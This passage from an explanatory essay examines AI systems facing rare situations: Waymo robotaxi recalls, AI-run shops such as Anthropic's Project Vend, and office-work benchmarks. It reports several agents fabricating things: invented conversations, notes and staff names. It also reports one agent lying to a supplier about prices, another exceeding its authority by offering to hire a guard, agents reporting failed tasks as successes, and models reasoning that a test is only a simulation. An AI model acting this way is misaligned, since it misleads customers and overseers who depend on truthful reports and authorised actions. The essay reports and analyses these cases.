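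Waymo repaired the fault with another update between 5 and 17 November, and in December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The recall formally recorded the defect and its remedy, and the cars didn't have to go back to a workshop. Waymo knew of 12 citations for the fault, all within about seven weeks, and of no collisions. Education Week (2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that the cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week. At 2,000 encounters a week, 12 citations would be fewer than one per thousand. Not every violation leads to a citation, but a test with a few hundred buses could easily miss a fault this rare.

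The Austin school district documented 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo cars. In one, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five of the violations happened after Waymo sent the district a letter on 5 November reassuring it about its software updates. Some of those cars may not have received the repair yet. But in November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the repair was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, when every car had the new software. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*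 (2026).

At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up students. The car sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

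Five human drivers passed the same bus during that stop. People break this rule often enough that Waymo's safety board considered how often they do it before deciding on the recall. People who pass a stopped bus are usually impatient or not paying attention, whereas Waymo's software misjudged what the bus was doing. Fines can deter impatient drivers, but the software has to be repaired, and until it is, every car in the fleet has the same fault.

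### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

The software had the right rule for this situation too. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that Saturday, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the traffic jams.

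A driver who has passed two sets of dark traffic lights and a row of dark shops understands that the power is out, and doesn't need anyone's approval to proceed at the third set. Waymo's cars lacked that context. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. In this one, Waymo suspended its service and had the cars pull over. It then began adding information about regional power cuts to the software so that the cars would hesitate less.

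Stopping to ask is a sensible precaution for a single car, but not for much of a fleet at once. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff deal with each car separately.

### Floods, roadworks and police officers

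On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. A human driver who can't tell how deep the water is knows that it could stall the car or carry it away, and that the safe choice is to turn round. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving when and where faster roads had a high risk of flooding. It recalled 3,791 vehicles and began work on a permanent repair.

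Errors at freeway roadworks have been harder to fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 incidents involving self-driving cars. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and entered roadworks. On one day in May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software failed to recognise the roadworks in some cases and gave too much weight to avoiding a different hazard in others.

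People know that a line of cones means "keep out", even if the gaps are wide enough for a car, because they understand there may be workers or a trench on the other side. Waymo suspended freeway driving and updated its software to recognise roadworks better, give them higher priority and slow down when the situation is unclear. It also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help. Freeway trips resumed in late June.

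The repair evidently did not cover every case. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after more cars entered construction zones, and the company stopped driving on freeways throughout the US, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that, according to the state, one car tried to pass a police cruiser that was deliberately slowing the traffic behind it. Waymo then filed a recall over closed freeway lanes but was still developing a remedy.

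Waymo filed a second recall at the same time, after a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of them. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. If so, the car behaved as though the instruction no longer applied once the officer was out of sight. Human drivers know that an officer behind a passing lorry is still there and still wants them to wait. Even babies learn to search for a hidden toy before their first birthday. Waymo had already updated its software by 6 November.

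In a more ambiguous case, a Waymo struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries. NHTSA is investigating whether the car drove cautiously enough while children were arriving at school. A good driver slows down there before seeing any child. Waymo argued that its car had braked hard enough to make the impact much less severe.

### How many miles it takes to prove that a car is safe

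A clean record is weaker evidence about rare failures than it seems. Suppose that a fleet drives n miles without a certain kind of failure, and that the true failure rate is r per mile. If each mile carries the same independent risk, the chance of having no failures is:

(1 − r)^n ≈ e^(−rn)

To find the highest rate that the record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5 per cent. Then rn = −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is:

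r ≤ 3/n

With a higher failure rate than this, fewer than one fleet in 20 would get through n miles without a failure.

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used this kind of reasoning to work out how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars did no worse, a company would need:

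n = 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

It would also need to drive that distance without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover it. If one death occurred, the 3 in the formula would become 4.7, and the distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

Measuring the death rate accurately takes much longer. A count of N random events has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 1.96/√N, so getting within 20 per cent of the true rate requires about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too small for one.

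Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so fewer miles are enough to say something about them. Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries or deaths in three of its cities, but the same clean record means different things in each:

| City | Miles driven | Upper bound per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Chance of a clean record at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 | less than 0.01% |
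| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 | 15% |

In Los Angeles, even the upper bound is less than a third of the human rate. In Atlanta, a fleet that was no safer than human drivers would have had about a one-in-seven chance of the same result.

The formula also assumes that the system stays the same, but Waymo keeps changing its software. Miles driven before September 2025 provide no evidence about a fault introduced by that month's update. The miles are also not independent, because cars with the same software fail together. The 13 freeway incidents happened on only three days, with five on one day and seven on another. A million miles on familiar streets therefore provide less evidence about how the system handles roadworks than driving through a few hundred different roadworks would.

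### How developers make up for missing experience

Simulation can put the cars in situations they have rarely or never encountered. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with its software. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results suggest that the software would prevent many deaths, but the test could not reveal mistakes that people seldom make, such as driving between cones, because it included only crashes involving human drivers.

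Developers can also generate new scenes. In February 2026 Waymo announced a simulator based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that produces interactive video. The simulator generates both camera images and laser-scanner data, for scenes as unusual as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Simulation suits driving better than housework, because a driving simulator mainly has to reproduce how things look and move, while a simulator for a robot hand also has to model friction and contact accurately. Someone still has to think of each situation, as with the easy boards missing from Bhatia's puzzle data, and the simulated people have to behave like real ones.

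General models trained on web data are another source of knowledge. The web has text and pictures about floods, school buses and hand signals, including many situations a fleet has never recorded. In 2024 Waymo researchers described EMMA, an experimental model built on Google's Gemini that turns camera images into a path for the car to follow. It could process only a few frames at a time, didn't use laser or radar data and needed a lot of computing power.

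Such knowledge might have helped with the flood, since many web pages explain why drivers shouldn't enter deep water. But Waymo's software had already detected the water, and in the school-bus cases it had applied the right rule before another rule overrode it. A general model can also fail to use relevant knowledge it has, as the car-wash question shows. So adding such a model to a car would fill some gaps in its knowledge but wouldn't guarantee that the car used that knowledge.

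Detailed maps show a self-driving car in advance where the lanes and traffic lights are, so it has less to work out for itself. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's safety record comes entirely from roads that the company has mapped. Maps are least useful when the road changes, which Fox News identifies as the difficulty with construction zones. The company can add planned closures to its maps if somebody tells it about them, but not a lane that the police closed five minutes ago.

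Remote staff fill some of the remaining gaps by using their common sense to answer a car's questions about its surroundings. This works if the car detects that it needs help, the employee answers correctly and enough employees are free. Each of these conditions failed at least once in the past year. The cars in Phoenix drove past closure signs they had not recognised, the employee in Michigan gave the wrong answer, and the power cut led to more questions than the staff could handle.

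### Narrowing the task until the data covers it

Engineers class Waymo's cars as Level 4, meaning they drive without supervision but only in certain places and conditions. No one has yet built a Level 5 car, which could drive anywhere a person can. Restricting the area is a large part of why Waymo succeeds. Its cars drive the same streets again and again, covering several million miles a week. The fleet therefore encounters a once-in-a-million-miles event, which one driver might meet once in a lifetime, several times a week, and one software update can enable every car to handle it.

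Narrowing the task further is also the fastest fix. Waymo restricted driving near possible floods within a day, long before it had software that could handle them. The Austin school district similarly asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while students were being picked up and dropped off, but the cars were still driving at those times in January.

A restriction on where or when cars drive works only if the company can identify the risky condition before a car meets it. Weather forecasts give some warning of floods, and maps show which roads are freeways. But power cuts come without notice, and cars can still meet police officers or children inside the permitted area. Restricting the area therefore reduces the range of rare situations a car may face but does not eliminate them.

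Each expansion of the service area also creates new gaps in the system's knowledge. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after its cars had driven well over 100 million miles, mostly on city streets. A year later it had withdrawn from freeways because its cars kept entering roadworks. It has begun preparing for more than 20 more cities, including London and Tokyo, where people drive on the left. Experience in Phoenix will help with much of the driving in these cities, such as judging a cyclist's speed, but the company will have to collect new data on local rules and road layouts. It also can't use crash rates from its current cities to determine how safe its cars will be in the new ones.

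## Running a shop and taking orders from the public

Everyone at a junction wants a driverless car to get through without a crash, but customers of an AI-run shop don't care as much whether it makes a profit, and some enjoy making it fail. In other respects, shopkeeping should suit a language model, because somebody else can stack the shelves and people have written a great deal about finding suppliers, setting prices and managing stock. Any current model can explain that a shop has to sell goods for more than it paid for them. In 2025 Anthropic began testing whether its models would act on that knowledge.

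### A month in charge of a fridge

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month that spring. Anthropic's partner in the project was Andon Labs, which also made Butter-Bench. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claude, which the staff called Claudius in this role, had instructions to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

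Claudius could search the web, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. It could also email wholesalers (secretly played by Andon Labs) and pay Andon Labs by the hour to restock the fridge. The shop's full history was too long for the model's context, so Claudius had a tool for keeping notes.

Claudius did some of the job well. It quickly found two suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk that somebody wanted, took up a suggestion to sell special items by pre-order, and refused orders for harmful substances. But it lost money. Anthropic's chart shows the shop's net worth falling from about $1,000 to below $800. An employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others had followed. The steepest fall came when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid.

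### Why each mistake happened

A model can make a bad business decision because it lacks knowledge, doesn't apply knowledge it has, forgets something, or has a trained habit of pleasing people. The information Claudius had at the time and what it did after somebody pointed out the mistake can help distinguish these causes.

Claudius quoted prices for the metal cubes without finding out what they cost, which it could have looked up. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account that it had made up. The real account details were local knowledge, so it should have checked its notes or asked instead of guessing, as DeepSeek-V3 did when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday.

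Claudius made the next two errors even though it had the facts it needed or could have looked them up. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. Six cans cost $15 online. Claudius may not have known that, but $100 for six cans of any soft drink was worth a quick search. It also charged $3 for Coke Zero beside a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, and kept the price after a customer pointed this out.

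The discounts are harder to explain. Claudius gave discount codes to people who asked, lowered prices it had already quoted, and gave away items including a tungsten cube. It offered 25 per cent off to Anthropic employees, who were about 99 per cent of its customers. When an employee questioned this, Claudius called the objection an excellent point and later announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

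Poor memory might explain the relapse, since the decision could have dropped out of the model's context, but not the original discounts. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven other shops, all vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, run by six different models. The agents often gave discounts even when explicitly instructed not to. Andon Labs thinks this is because developers train models to be helpful chatbots rather than to run a business.

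On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with a woman named Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed out that no such person worked there, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service, then claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon. The next morning it promised to deliver products wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It recovered after noticing that it was April Fool's Day. It then recorded in its notes an invented meeting in which security had explained that the whole thing was a prank.

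The relevant fact was in Claudius's instructions, which called it a digital agent. Anthropic doesn't know what set off the episode, but it mentions that parts of the set-up were deceptive (what was presented to Claudius as email was actually Slack) and that models are unpredictable when they work through very long records. A model continuing a long history of orders and deliveries may also drift towards writing like the people who usually write such records, but nobody has tested this.

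Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but that most of the failures could be fixed. It said the model needed more careful instructions and better business tools, and that learning and memory had been serious weaknesses. It also thought that training as a helpful assistant had probably made the model too quick to agree. For the longer term, Anthropic suggested reinforcement learning that rewards sound business decisions.

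### A Cybertruck for a dollar

The seven vending machines had made more than $14,000 in sales by August 2025, but none of the agents had made a meaningful profit. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 launched a "Happy Hour" when everything cost $1, including special orders, and agreed to sell a customer a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It also sold $50 of store credit for $1, and let another customer buy a thousand of these credits, worth $50,000, for $1,000, which he paid using the credits themselves.

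Andon Labs takes this as a sign that the agent lacked general reason and intuition as well as a commitment to profit. But when somebody asked whether the Happy Hour was financially viable, the agent worked out that the goods would cost about $493,000 against revenue of $40, and asked Andon Labs for help. It then cancelled the orders. The agent could do the calculation but hadn't done it until someone asked. Models behaved similarly when given the impossible requests in SaliTrap. Andon Labs also found that reminding agents of their profit goal worked well against a stream of exploitative requests, which it wouldn't have done if the agents didn't understand profit.

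A model could still make things up after a reminder not to, though. An agent using a small OpenAI model said that a pricing and finance team set its prices, but no such team existed. When a customer asked for names, the model wrote in its reasoning that it should not fabricate real ones, but then gave the customer four names.

### Better tools, a manager and a checklist

The second part of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published in December, describes a better-run business with machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Anthropic had moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. The agent now had software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser, reminders, and a way to collect payment before ordering. Its stock list always showed what it had paid for each item. Money-losing weeks largely disappeared.

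Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop an item's full price rather than part of it. Seymour refused over a hundred requests to be lenient with customers and approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite its manager, which ran on the same model and had the same blind spots. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. A third agent, which only designed and sold branded clothing and other merchandise, did better, probably because its job was separate.

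One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before quoting for a new product. Its prices went up and its delivery times got longer, but both became more realistic. Like Jo's step-by-step instruction for the car-wash question, the requirement made the model use what it already knew or could easily find. It did this without adding any new facts about retail.

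It's impossible to tell how much each change contributed, because Anthropic made many of them together. By then the customers had also tired of pestering Claudius for discounts and moved on to other tricks.

One engineer offered to set a price in advance for a large quantity of onions in January. Both agents favored the deal until a colleague told them that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. The law is popular trivia, so the models had probably encoded it but had nothing to prompt them to recall it. Few human shopkeepers would have known about it. Claudius's response to a report of shoplifting is harder to excuse. It tried to hire the person who reported the theft as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anybody.

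Anthropic then let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* test the system in their newsroom. The reporters talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). Adding a manager, Seymour, didn't prevent this. A reporter presented a forged document in which the company's board suspended Seymour's powers and all for-profit sales, and the two agents accepted it after some discussion. A person might also fall for a forgery, but would probably call a board member before giving everything away.

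### The simulated shop

Andon Labs also runs a simulation, Vending-Bench, in which a model manages a vending machine for a year. In the current version, which Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes, the model starts with $500, pays $2 a day for its pitch, finds suppliers and orders stock by email. The score is its bank balance at the end, averaged over several runs. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these results as of late September:

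| Model | Developer | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $5,422 |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | $35 |

The rise from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.7 shows how fast models have improved at this, but they still have a long way to go. Epoch AI reports that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. Astra's balance is a quarter of that, though the human figure was calculated rather than taken from actual play.

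Running out of memory doesn't seem to be the main reason models fail in the simulation. In the original version, every model had some runs in which it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order and then went badly off course. Steel.dev notes that these breakdowns weren't clearly linked to how full the model's context was, and that the models could store unlimited notes. They had trouble finding and using the right note at the right time.

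The simulation has dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds, but its sales depend on things like price, weather, season and the day of the week. A simulated shopper who thinks a drink costs too much doesn't buy it, while a real one may ask for a discount, claim that a manager promised it, and come back the next day with a forged document. The designers also had to think of every trick in the simulation in advance, whereas office workers keep inventing new ones.

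Real customers can also try many times to fool an agent. Andon Labs usually saw several such attempts a day at each of its office shops. If an agent resists 99 per cent of attempts and faces three a day, its chance of resisting all 90 over 30 days is 0.99^90, or about 40 per cent. The true chance is probably lower, because customers share the tricks that work.

Models also behave differently in the simulation. Opus 5.5 cut the prices it had really paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower prices. It also refused to give customers refunds, whereas Seymour had given them freely. These are different models, but their instructions differ too. Vending-Bench tells a model that only its bank balance counts. Training a model to please people evidently doesn't make it generous in every setting.

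Some models also know that the customers aren't real. AI Engineer (2026) reproduces a slide from an Andon Labs talk in which Claude Fable 5 reasons that it could skip a payment because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that in November, Claude Fable 5.2 remembered the benchmark's paper, including that each product has a set price sensitivity. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that a complaint was a test question. But it ordered in quantities too small for wholesale prices, bargained weakly, and came 12th.

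### A store, a café and fifteen websites

In 2026 Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 to run it at a profit. Luna, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes a shop with many candles, four copies of a book about mushrooms and no price tags. By September the money was down to $60,000, according to an SFGATE report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). New shops often lose money in their first months, so the loss alone is weak evidence of how well Luna did, and some of its mistakes are more informative.

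*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes a clear failure of memory. Luna, the AI manager, wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. The policy was still in storage, but Luna didn't look for it while one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training, but took no further action for months. Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out.

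Luna also makes perceptual mistakes. It heard "Olipop", a soda brand the shop stocks, as "lollipop" and told the customer the shop didn't sell those. In photos of the floor, it repeatedly mistakes a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asks a shop worker to pick it up, a mistake a human manager would stop making after being corrected once.

Willison (2026) reports in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona, an agent that runs a café in Stockholm for Andon Labs, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff explained this, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona may not have known about the missing stove, which is a local fact. But when fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches, even though plenty of text describes what goes into a sandwich.

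The newest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, used much stronger models. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the businesses launched on 30 November and that all of them lost money. Astra came first with an average loss of $89, but it spent little on advertising and sold nothing, so its small loss doesn't show commercial skill. Fable's five businesses made 11 sales in total and lost an average of about $203. Just over three days is too short to judge a new business, and most people would have lost money too.

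### Eighteen thousand cups of water

Taking orders at a fast-food drive-through is a much narrower job. The menu and prices are fixed, nobody has to find suppliers, and the system only has to turn speech into an order. By August 2025, Taco Bell had put voice ordering into more than 500 American restaurants, and it said the system had handled two million orders. People shared videos of the failures, including one in which a customer asked for 18,000 cups of water. In another, a man ordered a large Mountain Dew and the system kept asking what he wanted to drink with it.

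Any language model can explain that nobody wants 18,000 cups of water at a Taco Bell drive-through. As with the $1 Cybertruck, it is harder to get a system to check an order against that knowledge before accepting it. An absurd order does less damage in this case, though, because Taco Bell's system couldn't invent a discount or give away a PlayStation, and the staff who prepare the food would notice the order before filling any cups. A few popular videos are also not enough to estimate how often the system makes mistakes, especially with ordinary orders.

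Dane Mathews, Taco Bell's chief digital and technology officer, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the system sometimes let him down and sometimes surprised him. The company kept the system but began to reconsider where to use it. Mathews said that people might do better in busy restaurants with long queues, and that Taco Bell would coach its restaurants on when to rely on the system and when staff should monitor it or step in.

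That remedy is similar to keeping Waymo's cars off flooded roads, in that the company narrows the job and keeps a person available to help. A limit on quantities in ordinary software would also catch the next order for 18,000 cups of water without needing common sense, but it would not help the man with the Mountain Dew.

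## Doing office work inside a particular organisation

Nobody has listed everything an office worker needs to know, the way a drive-through menu lists everything a customer can order. How a particular organisation does its accounting, design or research is local knowledge that appears in no public data, so language models can't have learned it from such data. Office work suits them in most other ways, because it consists of text, numbers and software, and they have been trained on more text about these fields than any employee has read.

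A new employee spends the first few months picking up how the organisation works. She learns which of three spreadsheets with nearly the same name is the current one, who has to approve a chart before it goes out, and that the director reads only the first paragraph of a report. She hears that the team tried a certain survey two years ago and regretted it. She also learns that a "rough draft" in this office means something almost finished, and that people ignore half the rules in the handbook.

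Some of this is easy to pass on to a model, since somebody can point it to the right spreadsheet. The failed survey is harder because only two colleagues remember it, so the model will learn about it only if it asks or one of them thinks to mention it. The standard for a good chart is partly tacit. A head of design can reject a chart in seconds and still be unable to write a rule that would have prevented the problem. New employees mostly learn such standards by having their work sent back.

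### Testing models on Epoch's own work

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's tasks. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), researcher Anson Ho describes trying to hand over three of his tasks that February. Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model, but many of the predictions were wrong. ChatGPT Atlas, an agent that operates a web browser, copied an article into a publishing system and made up the footnotes.

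For the third task, Ho asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write a newsletter article about survey results he supplied, and told it to look at earlier articles for the style. After he gave it about forty comments over two rounds, the model fixed some problems but introduced others, and Ho decided he would rather rewrite the article from scratch. He attributed much of the trouble to weak data analysis, poor graphs and a lack of context about his writing preferences.

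In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported a larger test, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), each model received about as much context as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

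Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest. On average, their work met 65 per cent of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples.

One of the design tasks came with many examples of Epoch's house style. Fable crammed so much information into its graph that readers would have had trouble finding the point, while an Epoch designer given the same task produced a clean, simple chart. Fable had the examples, so a lack of documents can't explain the difference. It may have failed to work out the standard behind them, since part of what makes a chart clean is what the designer left out, and a finished chart doesn't show that. Fable may also have been unable to see that its own chart was cluttered, which would be a weakness in vision.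 We can't tell from this result which explanation is right.

Astra made another mistake when it had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token budget, the amount of text each could produce in one run, too low, so 22 per cent of the runs ended without an answer. Astra reported this as a key finding about the models' abilities. The mistake had little to do with local knowledge, because anyone who runs such experiments, in any organisation, should suspect the set-up when so many answers are missing.

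The conclusion is the same for newer models. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks. Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on that index, up from 166 for Fable 5.1, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). This large rise in general capability was not enough for Fable 5.2 to do Epoch's work unaided.

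The test was small and covered a single organisation, whose staff judged the results. It was also harsher than a real first week at work, because a new employee can ask a colleague what a good chart looks like, and her manager expects to send back her first attempt.

### When a task can be handed over

Hong and colleagues count a score of 65 per cent as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it. The models may also have met mostly the easier criteria. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that somebody could run. Because nobody knows in advance which criteria a piece of work fails, a person has to check all of it.

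Whether the model still saves time depends on how long the checking and repairs take. Suppose a task takes a person t hours. With a model, the person spends b hours writing instructions and c hours checking the result, and if the result fails, f hours putting it right. If the result passes with probability p, the expected time is:

b + c + (1 − p) × f

A ten-hour task might need one hour of instructions and two hours of checking when a model does it. If a failed result means starting again, as it did for Ho, f is ten hours, and the model saves time only if it passes more than 30 per cent of the time. If checking takes six hours, it has to pass more than 70 per cent of the time. But if a person can always repair a failed result in three hours, using the model saves time even if it never passes, so a model can be useful well before it is reliable enough to work unsupervised.

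To skip the checking, an organisation needs a much higher pass rate. The average cost of letting mistakes through has to be lower than the cost of looking for them:

(1 − p) × L < c

Here L is the number of hours lost to an undetected mistake. If a mistake loses 100 hours and a check takes two, it makes sense to stop checking only when the model is right more than 98 per cent of the time.

A basic chart is quick to check and easy to redo, so making one is among the first tasks to pass this sort of test. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work. Hong and colleagues therefore dropped the task from their test. This makes sense if the aim is to find what models still can't do, but it means the average score understates how much of Epoch's work models can do. If Epoch keeps removing tasks as models master them,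 the average could stay at 65 per cent for years while staff hand over more and more of their work to models.

Models don't reliably report their own failures, which makes it harder to reduce checking. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* covers tasks that span several office applications. In one analysis, Claude Opus had reported the task as done in 72 per cent of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84 per cent and Gemini in 91 per cent. Zapier sells software for automating such work, and GPT-5.4 is several versions old, so the exact figures matter less than the general pattern of agents reporting success when they have failed. Astra's confident report on its own faulty experiment is another example.

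### Freelance work, where the brief supplies the context

Freelance projects help separate a lack of local knowledge from other causes of failure. A client who hires a stranger has to put most of what matters into the brief and the attached files, so a model gets roughly the same information as a human freelancer would.

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety developed with Scale AI, consists of 240 such projects in fields including architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work on each project with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

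When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent managed 2.5 per cent, or six projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives these results for later models, of which Fable 5's dates from July 2026:

| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
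| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The rate rose more than sixfold in under a year, partly because the test setup improved. The three newest models had up to 24 hours per project, a full desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised drafts as a demanding client would. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, mainly because it costs more to run.

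Even so, Fable 5 fell short of the professional on about 84 per cent of the projects. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable's version was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a handsome picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was bare and malformed. Udari Sehwag, a researcher on the index, says in HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* that a window design can look beautiful, but no client will pay for it if the dimensions are wrong.

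A client's unwritten preferences explain few of these failures. More seem to come from models' weaknesses in vision, in operating professional software and in checking their own work, so local knowledge is only part of what keeps models from doing office work. The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge to replace the human judges, and it put GPT-5.5's rate at 17.9 per cent, compared with 6.3 per cent from the human judges. To notice the fake bathroom, the AI judge would have had to open the 3D file and look at it, and the agents themselves were bad at that kind of task.

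Projects that took professionals longer were no harder for the models. The models still couldn't do some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. So a manager can't choose which tasks to give a model by picking the ones that take people the least time.

A model could score highly on this index and still be unable to hold down a job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that such projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. An employee often has to find out what the project is and who it is for.

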